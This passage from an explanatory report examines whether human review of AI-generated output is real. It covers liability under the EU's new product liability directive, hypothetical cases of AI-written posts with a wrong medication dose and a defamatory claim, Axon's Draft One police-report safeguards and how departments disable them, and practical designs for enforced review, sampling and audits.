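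An approval queue is like the press in that its designer can foresee the misuse: people will click through hundreds of harmless posts without reading closely, and a sentence in the terms will do little to prevent it. But *Benavides* was about a car that killed someone, and a court might not apply the same rules to a misleading post. US courts are still working out when software counts as a product.

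### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The new directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, even if customers only use it through the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

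Suppose a dental clinic in the EU uses an AI tool to send aftercare messages, and the tool tells a patient to take five times the right dose of a painkiller. The tool's terms required the clinic to review each message, but nobody did, and the patient ends up in hospital. If she sues the vendor, several of the directive's rules would help her:

- The vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her, so a disclaimer in its terms is no defence against her claim.
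- The clinic's failure to review the message doesn't reduce what the vendor owes her, because the clinic is a third party. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can do that.
- If her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its approval logs. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the vendor can try to rebut this.

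A vendor with a human review clause would argue that the clinic should have caught the mistake. Under these rules, that argument no longer reduces the vendor's liability to an injured patient.

The patient could still lose, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product and the vendor could argue that a wrong dose is just wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that printing harmful health advice about a horseradish poultice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The patient would answer that her complaint is about software that writes and sends medical messages without a check. Courts haven't yet decided which view is right for AI output.

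The clinic may also end up paying, because a vendor that pays the patient may be able to get the money back if it has a valid indemnity from the clinic. The ban on contractual exclusions protects the injured person, but the directive leaves most questions about who can recover money from whom to national law. The patient would still have a second, possibly richer company to claim from.

Most of the harm that marketing posts cause falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. A patient who books an appointment because of an expired discount can't use the directive to recover the price difference.

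The directive takes effect through national laws. According to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A directive generally can't create duties for private companies by itself, so an Austrian patient may have to wait for a national law before relying on the new rules. The starting date could also cause disputes. The old rules still apply to products put on the market before that date, and it may not be obvious whether a cloud tool that launched in 2024 and changes every week is still the same product.

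The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission withdrew in 2025, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

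### Example: a scheduled post defames a local business

Suppose the dental practice turns on auto-approval before a holiday. Its tool writes a post about choosing a dentist and adds the false claim that a nearby rival, Elm Street Dental, "lost its licence last year over dirty instruments". The queue publishes the post on Friday night, and by the time somebody deletes it on Monday, 2,000 people have seen it. Elm Street loses $30,000 in business.

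Elm Street's best claim is against the practice, which published the accusation under its own name. The practice's followers saw no warnings about AI and had good reason to think that a dentist would know. In the US, a business that isn't a public figure generally has to show at least negligence, and leaving a queue unread during a holiday is good evidence of that. The practice had also promised its vendor that it would review every post, which makes its conduct look worse. In England, Elm Street wouldn't normally have to prove carelessness, but as a business it would have to show that the post caused or was likely to cause serious financial loss.

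A claim against the vendor is much less certain. Its software wrote the sentence and sent it out, which is more than a printer does, but no employee saw it and the practice had turned on auto-approval. Tedone considers the question of who, if anyone, is the publisher of an AI-generated statement one of the most difficult in this area. In the US, the vendor would probably also invoke Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. It isn't settled whether this covers text that a service's own AI wrote.

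The vendor would also point to its human review clause, but Elm Street never agreed to it. Elm Street could argue that the vendor should have foreseen that posts left unread in the queue would sometimes contain accusations against real businesses, and that the vendor could have held any post that named one. Elm Street would have a stronger case if it had told the vendor about the post on Saturday and the vendor had left it up.

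The model developer is further removed, since it returned a draft to the vendor's software and didn't decide to publish it. Elm Street would also struggle, as Walters did, to show what a careful developer would have done differently. Elm Street's claim would be better than his in other respects, because it has real losses and the post's readers had seen no warnings. But it isn't clear that a model's output counts as publication by its developer. OpenAI argued early in *Walters* that it doesn't, and the court let the case continue without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

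The EU's new directive would not help Elm Street, because it compensates only natural persons and does not cover damage to a company's reputation.

To see what the indemnity does, suppose a court holds the practice and the vendor equally responsible, and Elm Street can collect the full $30,000 from either of them. The vendor also spends $10,000 on lawyers. Leaving out everyone else's legal fees, the losses would be:

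| Outcome | Elm Street bears | Practice bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Full indemnity, and the practice can pay | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Full indemnity, but the practice has only $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Elm Street doesn't sue | $30,000 | $0 | $0 |

The vendor loses nothing if the customer has fully indemnified it and can pay, even though the court found the vendor half responsible. The vendor then has little financial reason to change the default for its other customers. If the customer runs out of money, the vendor has to cover the rest, so a vendor whose customers are mostly small businesses has less protection than its terms suggest.

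The last row may well be the most common outcome. A small business could easily spend more than $30,000 on a defamation case, so Elm Street might settle for a deleted post and an apology. It would then bear the loss itself, and no court would consider the clause.

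## Making review real, or dropping the claim

A customer that finds its review is nominal can enforce review of every item, have somebody check a random sample, or disclose that it publishes automatically and rely on other safeguards. The dental practice had done none of these. It had promised that somebody would read every post, but its tool did not ensure that anyone did.

Enforced review costs the most, but it gives a person a chance to stop each fault before it does harm. It suits output where one mistake is serious or hard to undo, such as medical advice, a loan refusal or a police report. Sampling is much cheaper and measures the output's overall quality, so it suits large numbers of similar items whose mistakes are easy to fix, such as product descriptions. Open automation works best where software can check the output against a reliable record, as with opening hours or appointment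 reminders.

A dental practice could set a different level of review for each kind of post. A dentist could approve every post with a clinical claim, the office manager could check a sample of the general ones, and the tool could post holiday closures without review.

### A gate for every item

If the practice could design its own approval queue, it would start by making the software enforce the same-version test. The tool would publish a version only after a person had approved that exact version, and any edit would cancel the approval. The rule would also have to cover publishing through the API, or a script could get around it.

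This would keep unapproved posts from going out, but it wouldn't prevent rubber-stamping. Capping the number of posts per session would help if the practice based the cap on how long a real check takes. At 65 seconds per post, a reviewer can check 27 posts in a half-hour session. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise when they are tired.

For a post with a price, the tool could hide the draft and ask the manager to enter the current price from the practice's list, so that she has to look it up before the draft can influence her. If her figure differs from the draft's, the tool holds the post. The tool should ask only about facts that matter, so it would skip this step for a post about new waiting-room chairs.

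Finally, the tool should record who opened each version, how long they had it open, and what they changed. This can't prove that the reviewer paid attention, since a post can be open while they do something else. Staff may dislike being timed, so the practice should tell them what the tool records and why.

The main drawback of real review is the time it takes. For the marketing agency with 1,080 posts a month, a 65-second check of each post takes 19.5 hours instead of three. At $40 an hour, that is $780 a month instead of $120, or about $18 more for each of its 36 clients. The agency could probably afford this, but it would have to raise its prices, accept a lower profit or draft fewer posts.

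### What extra steps do to reviewers

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested measures like these by giving 199 people advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received a recommendation with an explanation.

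But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. A vendor that asks customers which approval screen they like best may therefore remove the most effective one.

Asking for the reviewer's own judgment first doesn't have to take longer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first spent no more time on the task, but they found the AI less useful and were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. So this measure makes reviewers more independent, which helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong. The office manager can spot a wrong price but probably not a wrong claim about anaesthetics.

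Blocking people's actions can itself cause harm. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,981 clinicians to test a computer alert that nearly always stopped them from prescribing a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that interacts with it. After 57% of these alerts, the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers still ended the trial early, because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An approval queue needs a way to bypass it in an emergency, and the log should show who used it and why.

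None of these experiments involved someone clearing a queue of marketing posts. The practice should therefore run a seeded-error test before and after adding a step, and remove the step if the catch rate doesn't rise.

### Axon's Draft One

Draft One, software from the Taser maker Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. These reports are a strong candidate for enforced review. They can influence whether somebody faces charges, and officers rely on them when they testify months or years later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

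Axon's *Draft One*, a 2025 product sheet, lists "Required Human Review and Sign-Off" as a feature and states that officers must review each report, fill in the blanks and sign off on its accuracy. Axon also promises that when eight officers each save an hour per shift on paperwork, the department gains an extra eight-hour shift.

Parts of Draft One's design are good. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers can see the recording and its transcript beside the draft. The software leaves bracketed blanks where the recording lacks information, and it rejects a report that still contains one. Before submitting, the officer types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail and, by default, that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. Axon's log labels this step "Signed for a Draft One liability disclosure", a more candid description than the one in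 the product sheet.

Departments control most of the other safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the department can change |
|---|---|
| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On by default, but the department can turn it off |
| Absurd sentences that the officer must delete | The department can turn this on |
| Minimum share of words the officer must change | The department can set 10% to 40%, and choose whether to block the report or only warn the officer |
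| Statement above the signature | The department can rewrite it |
| Note in the report that AI drafted it | The department chooses the wording and whether to add it, and officers can delete it |
| Copy of the AI's original draft | Off by default, but the department can turn it on |

Many departments chose less protection. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon executives as saying that departments were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" on felonies and arrests. Axon's chief executive said of the absurd sentences that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it".

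Some departments also stopped disclosing the AI's role, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), an interview with the journalist who uncovered this for Mother Jones. Ferguson's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* names Lafayette, Indiana, and Fort Collins, Colorado, as two that turned off the default transparency settings. This evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so departments may have different settings now.

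### What the optional safeguards test

Even a department that turned everything on would learn less than it might hope. One of Axon's absurd sentences is about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", which an officer can spot while skimming. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives a more worrying example of a possible error, in which somebody says "yeah" to show that he is listening and the AI takes it as agreement or even a confession. To catch that, an officer has to remember the conversation or replay it. A useful seeded error would resemble this kind of misunderstanding.

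AI drafts sometimes contain errors as silly as Axon's. In Heber City, Utah, report-writing software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). A sergeant said the department learned from the incident how important it is to correct the reports.

Officers can easily satisfy the minimum-change rule without checking anything, because moving words counts as changing them. At the 10% setting, an officer with a 400-word draft could move a 40-word paragraph and submit the report. An officer whose draft was accurate would have to make pointless changes. Axon is also building a feature that learns each department's style so that drafts need fewer manual edits. If it works, the amount of editing will become even weaker evidence of review.

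In the version of Draft One for departments that keep their reports in another company's system, officers can also copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks for a signature. In Aurora, Colorado, officers typically paste the draft into Word, edit it there and then transfer it to the records system, a police spokesperson told Westword. An officer who copies the whole draft this way signs before she edits, so her signature covers a different version from the one she files. Even if she edits carefully, the report fails the same-version test.

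### The drafts that Axon didn't keep

A July 2025 EFF investigation, based on records from dozens of police agencies, found that Axon's Draft One saved neither the AI's original draft nor the officer's later versions. Once the officer closed the window, nobody could tell how many errors she had corrected, if any. An Axon product manager had told an audience that the company designed it this way to spare customers and prosecutors "more disclosure headaches".

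Some departments couldn't find the reports written with Draft One. Lafayette's police told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for its wording. EFF also learned of a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports at least three times.

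*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) quotes the full reply from Axon's spokesperson. Axon said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have always kept only the final version. It also said that a permanent log records every use of Draft One, and that departments could now export the number of drafts each officer had generated and submitted.

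The new export addresses part of EFF's complaint. The comparison with ordinary police practice is less convincing. When an officer writes her own report, her discarded wording seldom matters much, but with Draft One the discarded draft is the text she was supposed to check, and nobody can judge her review without it. The claim that officers must edit every report is also overstated, since the minimum-change rule is optional and an officer can just delete the blanks.

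EFF also went a little too far when it concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One. The log has separate entries for the request and the signature. If both entries show the time, the gap between them is the longest the officer could have spent reviewing in the tool before signing. Reading a 500-word draft once takes about two minutes at 240 words a minute, so a signature 40 seconds after the request would need explaining. A longer gap would prove little, because the officer may have been doing something else.

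### California's law and Axon's change

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on AI-written police reports on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, an agency has to:

- state in the report that AI wrote some or all of it, and name the program
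- have the officer sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true
- keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report
- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on

Utah's law, also passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer and requires officers to certify that they checked the report, according to EFF. EFF doesn't mention a requirement to keep drafts.

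EFF pointed out when Newsom signed the bill that Draft One couldn't meet the requirement to keep drafts. Axon's guide describes a feature, planned for December 2025, that saves the original draft but not the edited versions. It is off by default. Departments can also have the software delete a draft along with its footage, but Axon warns against this if they must keep reports longer than footage. A California department that overlooked either setting could break the law.

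This is an improvement because a department with the original draft, the final report and the recording can measure the share of AI errors its officers catch without planting errors itself. If a supervisor compares 50 reports with their recordings and finds 60 errors in the AI's drafts, 45 of which are gone from the final versions, the officers caught 75%. Neither state's law requires anyone to calculate this.

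The calculation takes time, and it isn't clear how much Draft One saves. The Heber City sergeant said AI saved him six to eight hours a week, but Stanley cites a randomised trial in one department in which officers with Draft One finished their reports no faster. They may have spent the time they saved on checking. Corrections can be slow. In Lafayette, one officer complained that errors in Form One, a separate Axon tool, made a form that used to take 30 seconds take three minutes. Axon says Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

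Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept any police narrative written with AI's help. Michigan departments were still considering Draft One in October, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). A department that buys it can keep the ban on using it for felonies and arrests, turn on draft retention and have supervisors compare some reports with the footage. Without these measures, the product mainly requires officers to deal with the blanks in the draft and sign their names.

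### Checking a random sample

If a customer can't afford to check everything, it can check some items properly. The number it needs depends on how common faults are. If a share *p* of posts is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one faulty post is:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of posts are faulty, a random sample of 149 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹) of including at least one faulty post. For the same chance, the customer would need to sample 299 posts if 1% were faulty, or 59 if 5% were.

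This is a good use of the agency's three hours. The account manager can check 149 posts properly, at 65 seconds each, in about two hours and 41 minutes, instead of glancing at all 1,080.

But the sample misses most of the faults. With a 2% fault rate, about 22 of the 1,080 posts are faulty. A sample of 149 contains three of them on average, so the other 19 go out unreviewed. Sampling helps estimate the quality of the posts, but it does almost nothing to protect a patient who reads one of those 19.

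The estimate is also rough. If the account manager finds three faults in 149 posts, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 5.8%. If she recognises only 60% of the faults in the posts she reads, her chance of finding at least one drops from 95% to 83%, and she would need a sample of 249 posts to get back to 95%.

Software should choose the sample at random from all the month's posts. If the account manager chooses, she may favour short posts or clients she likes, and the first 149 posts in the queue may come from only five clients. It also makes sense to check every post with a clinical claim and sample only the rest.

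Sampling prevents more harm if the agency does it before the posts go out and decides in advance what will stop the batch. It could hold the whole batch if the sample contains even one fault. With a 2% fault rate and a reviewer who catches every fault, that rule would stop the batch about 95% of the time. It would also stop about 14% of batches in which only one post in a thousand is faulty, so the agency might prefer to correct a single fault and hold the batch only if the sample contains two or more.

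### Publishing openly without review

When nobody is going to read the output, the honest course is to say so. The dental practice could print this under its automated posts: "Our software writes these posts from our price list. Nobody reads them before they appear. Please tell us about mistakes." A post probably needs a reviewer if the owner would be embarrassed to print that notice under it.

Such a notice lets readers be more careful, but it doesn't fix errors, and the practice may still be liable for them. The practice needs other safeguards, and the most useful one is to give the AI less to write. In a template such as "Whitening costs [price] until [date]", the software copies both values from the practice's records, so the model can't invent a discount. The records have to be right, because one wrong entry will appear in every post that uses it.

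Software can also check each post before it goes out and hold it if the offer has expired, the price doesn't match the list or the link is broken. It can hold anything that mentions pregnancy, children, medicines or another business, which would have stopped the false claim about Elm Street Dental. The practice should test these checks with seeded errors, as it would test a person. The checks will miss problems nobody thought of, such as a cheerful post on the day of a local disaster.

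A delay between drafting and publication helps if someone is assigned to review the draft during that time. If a day's notice goes to an inbox that nobody opens, silence counts as approval, as it does with Amazon's listing changes.

Since some errors will get through, the practice also needs to correct them quickly. It might have removed the post about Elm Street within an hour instead of on Monday if it had had a weekend phone number and someone able to pause the queue. It should also publish the correction where the people who saw the error will see it.

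One named person should be responsible for these safeguards. She should have a deputy for holidays, permission to switch the tool off, and a record of complaints. Without her, each safeguard can fail the way review did, because everybody assumes somebody else is checking.

### When review isn't optional

A customer can't always choose sampling or open automation. A California police department can't use either for AI-assisted reports, because an officer must sign every one. An EU employer can let software alone make decisions about people only under one of the GDPR's exceptions. A UK employer can usually do this if it provides the required safeguards. Checking a sample of the applications doesn't change these rules. The EU will also require human oversight of high-risk AI systems from December 2027.

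The EU is less strict about published text, where a clear label can replace review. But a contract may still require someone to read the text, as the rules of Postibo, MSN and OpenAI do for at least some output. Publishing that output unreviewed would breach the contract even with a label, so a customer that wants to skip review has to get the terms changed or find another provider.

### A one-page audit

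An auditor should ask for records instead of descriptions, because a policy shows only what is supposed to happen. EFF's guide to investigating Draft One suggests requesting a screenshot of the settings, which is quick to produce and hard to dispute. It also suggests requesting only a few weeks of reports to keep the cost down.

If nobody can produce the evidence for a step, that step fails.

| Step | Evidence to request | Counts as failure |
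|---|---|---|
| Read the clause | The vendor's terms, the model developer's policy and the name of the reviewer | The terms require review, but nobody has the job |
| Trace the route | A screenshot of all settings, a month of publications and approvals by version, and a trial with a harmless unapproved post | Any version went out without a person's earlier approval of it |
| Count the time | Items per reviewer, session times and the measured time for a real check | Reviewers have less time per item than a real check takes |
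| Test the reviewers | Seeded-error results for each kind of fault, with the number of seeds | The catch rate is below a minimum set before the test |
| Compare with the law | For decisions about people, notes on what the reviewer considered; for EU text on matters of public interest, proof that somebody checked the facts | The reviewer saw only a score or couldn't change the result, and the firm lacks the safeguards for automated decisions; or the text has neither a real review nor a label |
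| Find who bears the loss | The indemnity, any liability cap, the insurance policy and the complaints log | The customer has promised to cover losses it couldn't pay, or people harmed have no way to get a correction |
| Repair the design | A list of changes made after earlier failures, and a repeat of the test that failed | The same fault gets through again |
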